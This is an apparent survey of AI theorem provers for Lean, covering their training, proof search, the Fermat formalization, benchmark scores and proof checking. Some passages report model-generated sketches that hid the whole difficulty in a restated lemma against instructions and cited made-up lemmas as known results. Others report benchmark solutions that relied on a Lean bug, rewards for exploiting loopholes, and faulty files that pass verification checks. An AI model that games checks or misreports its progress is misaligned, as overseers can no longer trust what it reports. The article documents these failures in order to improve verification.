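theorem two_ab (a b : ℝ) : 2*a*b ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by
  have h₁ : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := by sorry
  have h₂ : 0 ≤ a^2 - 2*a*b + b^2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

Each `have` line states an intermediate claim. The last tactic, `linarith`, derives the theorem from h₂ by rearranging the inequality. A small prover with 7 billion weights then tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. Once it has replaced them all, the pieces form a complete proof that Lean can check.

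The subgoals also became training problems, in two versions. In the easier version, which helps complete the outline, the prover can assume the earlier claims, so it can prove h₂ from h₁ by multiplying out the square. In the harder version, it has to prove h₂ without h₁, which trains it to find ideas such as the square.

The first stage of training used expert iteration to produce a model that wrote proofs without explanation, which made each round faster. Ren and colleagues then collected hundreds of problems that the small prover could not solve as a whole but whose subgoals it had solved. They combined each finished proof with DeepSeek-V3's explanation and trained a model with 671 billion weights on these examples and the proofs from the first stage.

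Ren and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for proofs that the kernel accepted. The structure of its proofs often differed from the lemmas it had planned, so early in this stage they also penalized it for leaving out planned lemmas. They found that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps. The finished model solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems with up to 8,192 attempts at each. It also solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a difficult American undergraduate competition.

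### Learning to repair proofs and use tools

A model that gets only one chance to write a proof never learns to use Lean's error messages. Zhu and colleagues describe two later provers that use them. Goedel-Prover-V2 revises a complete proof in response to the compiler's errors. OProver also searches for relevant theorems, and its training data include sequences of failed attempts and repairs. Among models with 8 billion weights, OProver solved 9.0% of PutnamBench in 32 attempts and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 0.7%. The two provers also learned from different data, so this comparison does not measure the value of practicing repairs.

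Seed-Prover 1.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, takes this further. During reinforcement learning, it calls Lean and other tools many times within a single attempt and is trained on how it uses them. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports a score of 88% on PutnamBench. Its predecessor had proved 201 of 657 problems (31%) five months earlier, according to *Seed-Prover* (2025), using only its lightest search setting. The newer system also has a better search method, so the improvement cannot be credited to training alone.

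In a better-controlled comparison, Zhu and colleagues gave several of Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen models the same final training, on about 36,000 successful agent sessions. Before that, they trained some of the models on the collection of 33.7 billion tokens. This extra stage raised the average score of an older model, Qwen3-8B, on three benchmarks by 13.7 percentage points, but it helped the newer Qwen3.5 models less. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. MathOlympiadBench is another set of competition problems.

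| Model | miniF2F | MathOlympiadBench | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights, final training only | 92.6 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| Same, with the extra stage | 93.9 | 35.3 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights, final training only | 93.0 | 35.8 | 24.3 |
| Same, with the extra stage | 94.3 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, general-purpose | 95.9 | 52.2 | 39.7 |

Zhu and colleagues measured the 13.7-point gain with one attempt per problem and partly on other benchmarks, so it is not directly comparable with the table. Still, special training probably adds less when the starting model is better. The last row of the table is consistent with this. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the general-purpose model that wrote the agent sessions the Qwen models learned from, is much larger than they are and beat all of them without any of this training.

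### Do provers still need special training?

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) notes that a few years ago general-purpose models had little ability to write Lean and often needed Lean-specific training. Recent models have closed much of this gap. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, did far better than specialized provers on two benchmarks of proofs about computer programs. *Beyond the Library* (2026) cites a study in which Claude Code, with one added tool for checking Lean files, completed 87% of 189 proof tasks.

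The strongest evidence comes from *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026). Its program gives a general-purpose model tools for searching Mathlib and running Lean, without training it further, and keeps it working until a checker accepts the proof or the money runs out. One of the benchmarks, FATE-X, has 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of them in this program, compared with 33 for Seed-Prover 1.5 ten months earlier.

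Part of that difference comes from the newer, stronger model, but cheaper models also did well. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 of the FATE-X problems, compared with 34 for Leanstral 1.5, which the French company Mistral built for Lean. On 100 solved problems from the Formal Conjectures repository, DeepSeek V4 Flash matched AlphaProof's 50 solutions with a spending limit of about 30 cents per problem, and reached 64 with a limit of $4.89.

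General-purpose models may also have been trained to write formal proofs. Companies disclose little about the training of their best models, which may include a great deal of Lean, or reinforcement learning in which the kernel checks the proofs. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much of the benchmark was in the models' training data, though for recent competitions they used models that predate the problems. The comparisons also mix models of very different sizes and ages. A direct test would compare one leading model with and without extra prover training, as Zhu and colleagues did with smaller models.

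The evidence shows that a separate prover is no longer necessary for good results, but not that training on proofs is useless. A person who wants a particular theorem proved should probably try a strong general-purpose model with access to Lean first. Special training makes more sense for people who need a small model they can run cheaply on their own machines. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, a general-purpose Qwen model with 35 billion weights solved 3.4% of PutnamBench in one attempt per problem, while their trained model with 9 billion weights solved 24.9% in eight attempts. The extra attempts account for some of that difference, but a model of this size still seems to benefit a lot from special training.

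## Searching for a proof with a trained model

Even a well-trained model rarely proves a hard theorem on the first try. But it can try many times, and Lean can check every attempt, so a lot depends on how a program chooses what to try next. Some programs explore a tree of single tactics, while others run teams of agents on one theorem for days.

### Searching a tree of proof states

A prover that writes one tactic at a time can explore a tree. The root is the original goal, and each branch is a tactic that leads to a new proof state. In best-first search, a program keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored. It takes the most promising state, has the model generate several tactics, runs them in Lean, discards those that cause errors, and adds the new states to the list. It stops when it reaches a state with no goals left.

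A simple way to score a state is to multiply the probabilities that the model gave to the tactics leading to it. If the model gave 0.5 to the first tactic and 0.2 to the second, the resulting state scores 0.1, so the program will explore it after a state reached by a single tactic with probability 0.3. Scores fall with every step, so this search favors short proofs and may never get far into a long one. Many provers therefore also use a model that estimates how likely a state is to be provable, as GPT-f did.

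Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, also counts how often it has tried each branch. In each round, the program moves down from the root, taking the branch with the highest score at each step. The score is the estimated chance of success plus a bonus that shrinks with every visit, so the program still occasionally tries branches that looked poor at first. At the end of the path, the model proposes new tactics, the predictor estimates their chances of success, and the program updates the estimates along the path.

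A tactic may leave several goals, all of which must be proved, whereas a player in a game needs only one good move. If a tactic leaves two unrelated goals with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 of being proved, the chance of proving both is only 0.09. The search should usually spend its time on the harder goal, because proving the easier one doesn't help unless the harder one is also proved.

### Whole proofs, repairs and library search

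A model that writes whole proofs can make many independent attempts. If each succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. The attempts can run in parallel, but information from failed attempts isn't used in the others.

In a repair loop, the model gets the failed file back with Lean's error messages and edits it. An error message points to a line and often shows the proof state there, so the model can keep the parts that work. One common error is a slightly wrong name for a library theorem. Mathlib is too large to fit in a prompt, so provers often have a search tool. Typically, a neural network converts the goal and every library theorem into lists of numbers, with similar lists for related texts. The tool then returns the theorems whose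 lists are closest to the goal's.

### Breaking a theorem into lemmas

Suppose the task is to prove that for every natural number n there is a prime larger than n. Euclid's argument, in modern form, considers n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Some prime p divides n! + 1. If p were at most n, it would also divide n!, and so it would divide the difference, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so p is larger than n. A model can turn this into an outline:

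```
theorem big_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n < p := by
  have h₁ : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ∣ n.factorial + 1 := by sorry
  have h₂ : ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → p ∣ n.factorial + 1 → n < p := by sorry
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hd⟩ := h₁
  exact ⟨p, hp, h₂ p hp hd⟩
```

The symbol ∣ means "divides". The last two lines take the prime that h₁ provides and use h₂ to show that it is larger than n. Lean accepts the outline, so the theorem follows if both claims hold. A search tool should be able to prove h₁ almost directly from Mathlib's theorem `Nat.exists_prime_and_dvd`, which gives a prime divisor of any natural number except 1. A second search can prove h₂ at the same time.

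An outline can also compile when one of its lemmas is false. For example, the model might claim that n! + 1 is always prime, which would finish the proof immediately. The claim holds for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 (giving 2, 2, 3 and 7), but 4! + 1 is 25. A prover could use its whole search budget on this lemma, because a failed search looks much the same whether a lemma is false or just hard. So it helps to calculate a few cases before starting, and to try to disprove each lemma as well as prove it.

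The number n! + 1 appears nowhere in the theorem, and thinking of it is the creative part of the proof. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry, uses its neural network only for ideas of this kind. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the network proposes extra constructions, such as a new point, and a symbolic engine derives consequences using geometric rules and algebra. For example, to show that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, the network might add the midpoint D of BC. The engine can then show that triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides and so equal angles. The network may suggest a useless point, but it cannot introduce a false step, because the engine does all the deduction. However, the system only works in a restricted geometric language. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaGeometry 2 worked on the geometry and AlphaProof on the other problems, and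 together they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score.

### AlphaProof Nexus on open problems

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested proof search on hundreds of unsolved problems. Their framework, AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a Lean file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of its proof. Markers in the file show which parts an agent may edit. If the problem is a yes-or-no question, the agent can fill in "true" or "false" and must then prove its answer.

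The basic agent is a set of independent repair loops. In each loop, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, and Lean compiles it after every edit and returns any error messages to the model. If a session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, the model adds a comment with lessons from the session, and a new session starts from that file. When one loop finishes a proof, the others stop.

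The full agent adds two pieces of machinery. One is AlphaProof, which the model can call on an open subgoal and which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. (Here AlphaProof runs a short tree search and does not train on variations of the problem.) The other is a shared database of partial proofs, called sketches, from which new sessions start. The idea comes from evolutionary search, which keeps good candidates and varies them. But a proof is either complete or not, which gives no score for choosing between two incomplete ones. So a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven sketches at a time by how plausible, clear and original they are, and a program turns the rankings into Elo ratings like those of chess players. It then chooses the sketch with the highest value of

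q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1),

where q is the rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v is the number of times the program has already chosen this sketch, and V is the total for the 64 best sketches. If V is 100, a sketch with q = 0.9 that the program has chosen 19 times scores 1.0. A sketch with q = 0.6 that it has chosen only three times scores 1.1 and goes next. The formula plays the same part as the bonus in Monte Carlo tree search.

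The full agent worked on Erdős Problem 125. Let A be the set of numbers whose base 3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let B be the same for base 4. The question is whether the sums a + b make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N for all large N. Counting does not settle this, because A has roughly N^0.63 elements up to N and B has roughly N^0.5, so there are more pairs than numbers.

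The agent answered "false" and wrote an outline with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them but failed on the fourth, which contained nearly the whole problem. The agent then split that lemma into smaller ones. One is that a power of 3 and a power of 4 can have a ratio as close to 1 as desired, and another is that the sums leave a gap near such powers. The largest element of A below 3ᵐ is about half of 3ᵐ, and the largest element of B below 4ᵏ is about a third of 4ᵏ, so if both powers are close to N, no sum falls between about 5N/6 and N. AlphaProof proved all the new lemmas, and the finished proof repeats this thinning at many scales.

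The full agent attempted all 353 Erdős problems that had Lean statements in the Formal Conjectures repository at the time, stopping after 3,000 sessions on any it had not solved. It solved nine. Two of them, about sets in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones, had been open for 56 years. The nine come from seven of Erdős's numbered problems, and two are variants of a problem's main question. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, after first proving test lemmas about the opening terms of each sequence. People reviewed the statements of all these results.

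Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in model use, and AlphaProof added about $60 per problem. These figures leave out the 344 failures. If each failure cost only $100, including them would add about $3,800 to the cost of each solved problem.

### Does the extra machinery help?

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested simpler agents on the nine solved problems, and the basic agent solved all nine. On the six problems in their main comparison, the full agent was two to five times cheaper on two, including Problem 125, but about twice as expensive on the other four. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

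The choice of problems favors the full agent, because a problem that only the basic agent could solve would not have been included. The basic agent still solved all nine, which suggests that most of the ability came from the language model and Lean's error messages. The cost comparison is weaker evidence, because costs varied widely between runs and the full agent made only ten attempts at each problem.

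Later results mostly favor simple agents. In *OEIS Open*, a single model with a text editor, a command line and a $50 limit per problem resolved 147 of the same 492 conjectures. The average cost per solution was $6 to $10, depending on the model, about the same as for AlphaProof Nexus. Two of the three models were a few months newer than the one in AlphaProof Nexus, which could account for much of the gain. A better test in the same study kept the models fixed and added helper agents, a lasting memory and a to-do list, but these did not increase the number solved in a sample of 100 conjectures. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers did not help either. Each tenfold increase in the budget raised the share of conjectures solved by roughly ten percentage points.

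Problem 125 is the exception, because every attempt hit Lean's time limits when Moalla and colleagues ran their own simple program on it. A more complex agent may still be worth its cost on the hardest problems, though Tsoukalas and colleagues expect its advantage to shrink as models improve. None of these agents routinely solves hard open problems at such prices. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty and allowed $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and four other systems solved none.

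The failed runs of AlphaProof Nexus show why progress is hard to judge from outside. In a sample of them, the highest-rated sketches often put the entire difficulty into one `sorry`, in a lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, despite instructions not to do this. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the model had made up but described as known results. Such a sketch can have nineteen proved lemmas and one open one and still be no closer to a proof. A better way to judge a run is to read the open lemmas and check whether any of them is as hard as the theorem.

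### Keeping a long proof on course

Formalizing a research paper can take hundreds of lemmas that depend on one another. An agent that changes a definition to make one proof compile may break proofs elsewhere. Worse, the other proofs may still compile but no longer lead to the intended theorem. An agent working for many hours can also start proving correct lemmas that the theorem does not need.

LeanMarathon, the system of Zhang and colleagues, is designed to contain these errors. It keeps the whole project in one Lean file, the blueprint, which gives each lemma's formal statement alongside a statement and proof in ordinary language. One agent drafts the blueprint. Once the main statements have passed review, worker agents each prove a single lemma whose prerequisites are finished. A worker may edit only its own part of the file. If a lemma appears to be wrong, the worker reports it, and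 a separate agent repairs the affected lemmas. A program, rather than an agent, decides whether to accept each change, and it rejects a change if the lemmas cited in the written proof differ from those used in the Lean code.

In three runs on two papers about Erdős problems, LeanMarathon proved all seven main theorems, with 258 lemmas and theorems in total. Aristotle, a commercial prover working as a single agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours. The two systems differ in more than their organization, so the result does not show how much the blueprint contributed.

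### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used more than a hundred times as many theorems. It follows the argument that Andrew Wiles completed with Richard Taylor in the 1990s. A counterexample to Fermat's claim would produce a Frey curve. The proof shows that this curve would have to correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function, and then that no suitable modular form exists.

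The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from DAPLab at Columbia University, adds that they duplicated one another's work. The successful attempt used DAPLab's platform, also called Prove2Me, which keeps every theorem statement in a shared graph. An agent can prove a theorem by assuming the statements below it in the graph, while other agents prove those. Each statement also has a plain-language description, so agents can search for existing results.

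Dozens of agents, all running an internal version of Claude, worked from August 7 to August 17, 2026, and produced about six billion tokens. Human staff wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems from the graph and has about 13 million lines.

The agents greatly overestimated how long their work would take. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives an example from the fifth day. That morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but the agents finished the part they needed that evening.

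Before an agent started a proof, other agents usually checked that the statement was true, which caught several false lemmas early. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, but a second found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about, before anyone had started a proof that relied on the lemma. On the ninth day, agents found another false statement, corrected it, and proved the whole branch that depended on it in less than three hours.

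The platform saved a great deal of computing by compiling each proof separately, against only the statements it used, but a mark of "proved" therefore did not yet cover the whole chain. After the run, the team recompiled every piece and then built them all as a single project. A full build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. When Buzzard compiled it for Xena's *FLT* (2026), it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib. On ordinary problems, Lean's checks are a much smaller part of the work. In *Eureka* (2026), a public proving service tested on eight benchmarks, the language model took 86% of the running time and Lean's checks took 9%.

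The finished code is very hard to read. Anthropic published it without comments because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Claude's own review found that about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The repetition is a side effect of agents working on separate pieces in parallel. The code is also fragile. Updating to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib required changes to 26% of the proof files, most of which had to be repaired individually. The proof includes famous theorems, such as Mazur's theorem, only in the special cases it needs, so other projects cannot cite them as the general results.

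Buzzard leads a separate project, funded for five years, to formalize a more modern proof of the theorem. He wrote that Anthropic's work reveals essentially nothing new about the mathematics, because number theorists already trusted the proof, but a lot about how quickly machines can now formalize thousands of pages. He is continuing his project, partly to add general definitions to Mathlib and partly to write a guide that lets people explore the modern proof.

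## Measuring provers on benchmarks

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a single target, so it gives little idea of how often the same prover would succeed on other theorems. To estimate that, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of formal statements. Anyone can run a prover on the set and count the proofs that Lean accepts, but the count is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions.

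### What pass@k measures

The usual score for a model that writes whole proofs is pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. A prover with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about a 96% chance of solving it within 64 attempts, since the chance that all 64 fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%.

A large k favors a prover with a small chance of solving each of many problems. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. Prover A always solves the same 50 and never the others, so it scores 50% for every k. Prover B has a 5% chance of solving each of the 100, so it scores about 5% at pass@1 and about 96% at pass@64. A is the better choice for someone who wants a quick answer, and B for someone with a lot of computing power, since the kernel can reject the failed proofs with little computation.

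*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 93.03% on the miniF2F test problems at pass@2048, against 92.2% at pass@8192 for the 32-billion-weight version of Goedel-Prover-V2. The gap is only two of the 244 problems, and the fourfold difference in attempts is more impressive.

For agents, k hardly measures effort. Logical Intelligence, a company that sells formal verification, launched its agent once per problem in each run on PutnamBench, but its *Aleph Prover* (2026) reports an average of 2,538 calls to Lean per proof and a maximum of 37,061. One attempt by such an agent has little in common with one attempt by a model that writes a proof and stops. Cost is a better measure, though prices change. The company NEAR AI reported $0.17 per PutnamBench problem, which would be $0.49 at the newer prices that *Eureka* uses.

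### Budgets, versions and tools

*ProofBench* (2026), a public leaderboard for graduate-level problems from the evaluation company Vals AI, tested one system, Aleph Prover, under two budgets. With limits of $75 and 90 minutes per problem, Aleph proved 99 of 100 problems. Logical Intelligence then asked for a second run with limits of $500 and 24 hours, and Aleph proved all 100. The extra proof cost $113. Three more tries at that problem under the old limits had all failed, so luck is unlikely to explain the improvement. Vals AI ran every other system only once.

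Limits on turns can matter even more. The language models on that leaderboard get 40 turns per problem and score only if they submit a proof. Nearly every proof DeepSeek V4 submitted was correct, but it ran out of turns on most problems and scored 16%. The related DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 54%. In *Eureka*, V4.1 Flash could take 10,000 turns and restart from saved work, and it proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. The problems are different, so the budget does not explain the whole gap, but 54% is not a reliable upper limit on what the model can prove.

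The difficulty of a problem depends on the library version. A newer Mathlib may contain the lemma that a proof needs, and a renamed theorem can break a proof that used to work. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises. The original version spelled out what a "perfect set" is because Mathlib had no definition. A later version uses Mathlib's own definition, which comes with many lemmas. The two definitions are mathematically equivalent, but a prover working on the old version has to prove this before it can use those lemmas. At least five versions of miniF2F are in wide use, and papers often don't state which one they tested on.

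Provers can also have different tools available in the same test. Vals AI could not switch off web search for Aristotle, the commercial prover, which used it on 60 of the 100 problems and scored 86%. Aristotle solved all 40 problems on which it did not search and 46 of the other 60. It may have searched mainly when it was stuck, so this doesn't show that searching hurt. Aristotle could also write separate lemmas, while the language models had to fit everything into one proof.

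Evaluations differ in which proofs they accept. The tactic `native_decide` settles a goal by running compiled code, so accepting the proof requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Vals AI used to reject such proofs and now accepts them, a change that altered the results of seven models by one problem each. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend forbidding or restricting the tactic.

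A test is more informative when it changes one thing at a time. *LeanSearch v2* (2026), which describes a tool for searching Mathlib, tests several search tools in the same simple proving loop, so any large difference in the number of proofs found comes from the search tool.

### miniF2F and PutnamBench

miniF2F has 488 problems, half of them for testing. When Kunhao Zheng, Jesse Michael Han and Stanislas Polu introduced it in 2021, the best score in Lean was 29.2%. HyperTree Proof Search reached 41.0% in 2022 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 88.9% in 2025. Later in 2025, Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 test problems. The scores come from different versions and budgets, so the steps are not exact, but the direction is obvious. miniF2F can still show whether a small, cheap model is any good. It can no longer rank the best systems.

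PutnamBench followed the same path in about two years. When its makers released it in July 2024, George Tsoukalas, one of them, wrote on the Lean users' forum that all the methods they tried had together solved one of its 640 Lean problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of 658 in 2025, and Seed-Prover 1.5 reached 88% later that year. On August 25, 2026, Aleph Prover became the first on the leaderboard with all 672. By November 13, five entries there had reached 100%, according to *Eureka*, so the interesting differences are now in cost and conditions:

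| System | Solved | Cost per problem | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI | 100% | $0.17 | two repaired statements, older token prices |
| Forall | 100% | $3.52 | closed model |
| Midas Prover | 100% | $6.17 | separate "no-answer" track |
| Humanfia | 100% | $44.50 | closed model |
| Aleph Prover | 100% | $73.98 | corrected 28 statements along the way |
| Eureka | 99.7% | $0.17 | open-weight model, restarts from saved work |

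Eureka's cost counts its failures. It proved 85.7% of the problems on the first attempt, and restarts supplied the rest.

### Harder sets

FormalQualBench has 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) reported ten solved in May 2026, compared with eight for OpenGauss, the best earlier open-source system. One of the ten took 4 hours and 40 minutes, over the four-hour limit, so the fair comparison is nine against eight. A difference this small could easily be luck. Claude Code solved four of the problems on its own, five with one kind of add-on and three with another. *FormalQualBench*'s description predicted that systems would solve nearly all the problems within a few months, and models have improved a lot since May.

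The two harder sets in the FATE series, FATE-H and FATE-X, each have 100 algebra problems. When they appeared, the best model solved 3% of FATE-H in 64 attempts and none of FATE-X. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of the FATE-X problems in the program of Moalla and colleagues.

FormalProofBench takes its problems from qualifying exams and graduate textbooks, and the best model in its first evaluation solved 33.5% of them. The current leaderboard, ProofBench, uses a revised version of the benchmark, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. On October 29, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Aleph Prover were tied at 100%. Sonnet was the cheapest of them, at 56 cents per problem.

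These sets mostly consist of self-contained theorems. RLMEval is closer to research work because its theorems come from real Lean projects and depend on their definitions. *Turing Agent* (2026) uses 248 of them and provides each theorem's informal proof and the project's code, so the task is to formalize a known argument. *FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,937 smaller gaps extracted from proofs about machine learning. Provers that did well on competitions did much worse on the harder gaps, which often come with long lists of mostly irrelevant assumptions.

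StochBench is one of the few benchmarks that current systems have not exhausted. It has 450 statements about random processes, such as queues and Brownian motion, and Eureka proved 354 of them. Eureka proved 111 of the 114 statements that use definitions already in Mathlib, but only 243 of the 336 about objects that Mathlib does not define, whose properties the statement has to assume. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore probably comes from gaps in Mathlib.

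The Lean project runs a leaderboard called lean-eval for hard theorems that people have already proved. Axiom Prover leads it with 264 solved, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture and Milnor's theorem that exotic seven-dimensional spheres exist. An earlier leader, ByteDance's Seed Prover, had solved 45. The choice of problems affects the ranking here too. According to Lean's introduction to the board, its organizer usually dropped a candidate problem if Aristotle could solve it in one query, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage.

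### Contests

Contest problems are new on the day of the contest, so a system that takes part live cannot have seen them in training. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) for formal proofs.

At the 2025 IMO, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points with proofs in ordinary prose, which people had to grade. Seed-Prover proved five of the six problems formally in Lean. For the 2026 IMO, *Eureka* lists AxiomProver, HOA and EasyProver as having proved all six problems in Lean. The Eureka system proved five, in runs that built on earlier unfinished work.

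AxiomProver achieved the first perfect formal score on a full contest of twelve problems, the Putnam Competition of December 6, 2025. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor handed over the problems after each session began. AxiomProver proved eight in Lean before the exam ended and the other four in the following days. The proofs are long, and the one for problem A3 has 1,333 lines and 78 theorems, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

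Several systems have since matched the score of twelve. MerLean-Prover took a total of 789 minutes, compared with 2,577 for AxiomProver. But it ran months later, on a newer model and after Axiom had published its proofs, so its time is weaker evidence than a same-day result.

### What distorts a score

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test problems or their solutions. PutnamBench leaves out formal proofs to limit this, but people have published prose solutions to Putnam problems for decades. A model that has memorized the idea of a proof only has to write it in Lean.

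Renaming everything in a familiar problem can help show whether a prover has memorized it. The Natural Number Game teaches Lean by having players build up arithmetic from basic axioms. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, took 68 of its theorems and scrambled the names of every definition, operation and theorem. A fact such as 0 + n = n then becomes a claim about an operation and a constant with unfamiliar names, but the logic and the proof stay the same. Five models tried each theorem five times at each of six levels of scrambling, without feedback from Lean.

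GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved significantly fewer theorems when the names were replaced with random strings. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which reason at length before answering, showed no significant loss. This suggests that the first two relied partly on familiar names, but it does not rule out memorization in the other three. The scrambled theorems keep the structure of ordinary arithmetic, which a model might recognize, though none mentioned doing so. GPT-5's result was also close to significant (p = 0.086). All five models took longer on the scrambled theorems, perhaps only because random strings take more tokens to read and write. All five are also old by now.

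Mis-stated problems can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and found 398 defects that a machine could certify, such as false or vacuous statements. Some defects appear in several versions, so this count does not give an error rate. Two provers tried 20 of the flawed problems and solved none. After people corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, and pass rates on ProofNet fell when people repaired its weakened statements.

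Benchmark checks sometimes accept invalid proofs. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in the tactic `apply?`, which searches for a theorem that fits the goal, could make a file appear to succeed although the kernel had not checked the theorem. At least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's reported solutions relied on this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. A simpler loophole arises when a benchmark file states its problem as an axiom, because a prover can then cite the axiom instead of proving the problem.

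The last distortion comes from how results are reported. If a system solves each of twelve problems with probability 90%, a single run solves all twelve only 28% of the time, but the best of ten runs does so about 96% of the time. Pooling results from different settings can also raise the score. *The Three Horsemen* (2025), from the trading firm G-Research, reports that its best single setup found 213 proofs on PutnamBench and that all its setups together found 220. Readers need both numbers to see how much pooling added.

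Settings chosen after a contest are harder to spot. In January 2026, when a team announced that its agent had solved the Putnam problems, a participant on the Lean users' forum asked whether people had picked the settings after seeing the problems or adjusted them in response to failed attempts. The participant argued that, if so, the result was closer to a collaboration between people and a machine.

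## Checking a machine-written proof

Some provers have received credit on benchmarks for proofs that Lean's kernel never checked. A proof posted online can have the same defect, so a reader who wants to rely on it needs to know which checks to run and what each can miss.

How carefully a proof should be checked depends on where it came from. Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the reader or exploit a bug. It counts every unreviewed AI-written proof as malicious. This may be too pessimistic, since Breitner (2026), one of Lean's developers, reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The extra checks still seem worthwhile, because a model trained on the kernel's feedback earns the same reward for exploiting a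 loophole as for a valid proof, and most of the checks take little human work.

### Building the code in a sandbox

The first step is to compile the project, usually with `lake build`. Lean stops with an error if a tactic fails, if a goal remains open, or if the kernel rejects a proof.

Compiling a Lean project also runs its author's code. A tactic is a program that can do anything the user's account can, such as deleting files. The build should therefore run in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can read and change. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox and soon ran out of memory. He recalls on Xena that he told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. A sandbox also protects later checks. Lean's developers warn that a malicious library can compromise the computer during the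 build, after which no other check can be trusted.

A clean build is weak evidence that a proof is correct if the file comes from an untrusted source. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven short Lean files that all build without errors. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one that 1 is prime. The table shows the results of four checks on each file. One check uses nanoda, a proof checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, independently of Lean's own kernel. Sonny set it to allow only Lean's three standard axioms.

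| What the file does | Build | Axiom list | Replay in Lean's kernel | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proves 2 + 2 = 4 in the ordinary way | passes | empty | accepts | accepts |
| Assumes 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | passes | shows the axiom | accepts | refuses |
| Uses `sorry` to prove 2 + 2 = 5 | passes, with a warning | shows `sorryAx` | accepts | refuses |
| Proves 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system with one element | passes | `propext` only | accepts | accepts |
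| Changes the meaning of + and proves 2 + 2 = 5 | passes | empty | accepts | accepts |
| Defines "prime" so that 1 is prime | passes | `propext` only | accepts | accepts |
| Turns off the kernel and proves 2 + 2 = 5 | passes | empty | rejects | rejects |

Three of the six faulty files get past all four checks.

### Placeholders and axioms

A text search for `sorry` finds most unfinished proofs. But in a large project, the word may be in an imported library, and Lean's warning about it is easy to overlook. An editor can also show Lean's check marks beside a theorem that depends on unfinished lemmas.

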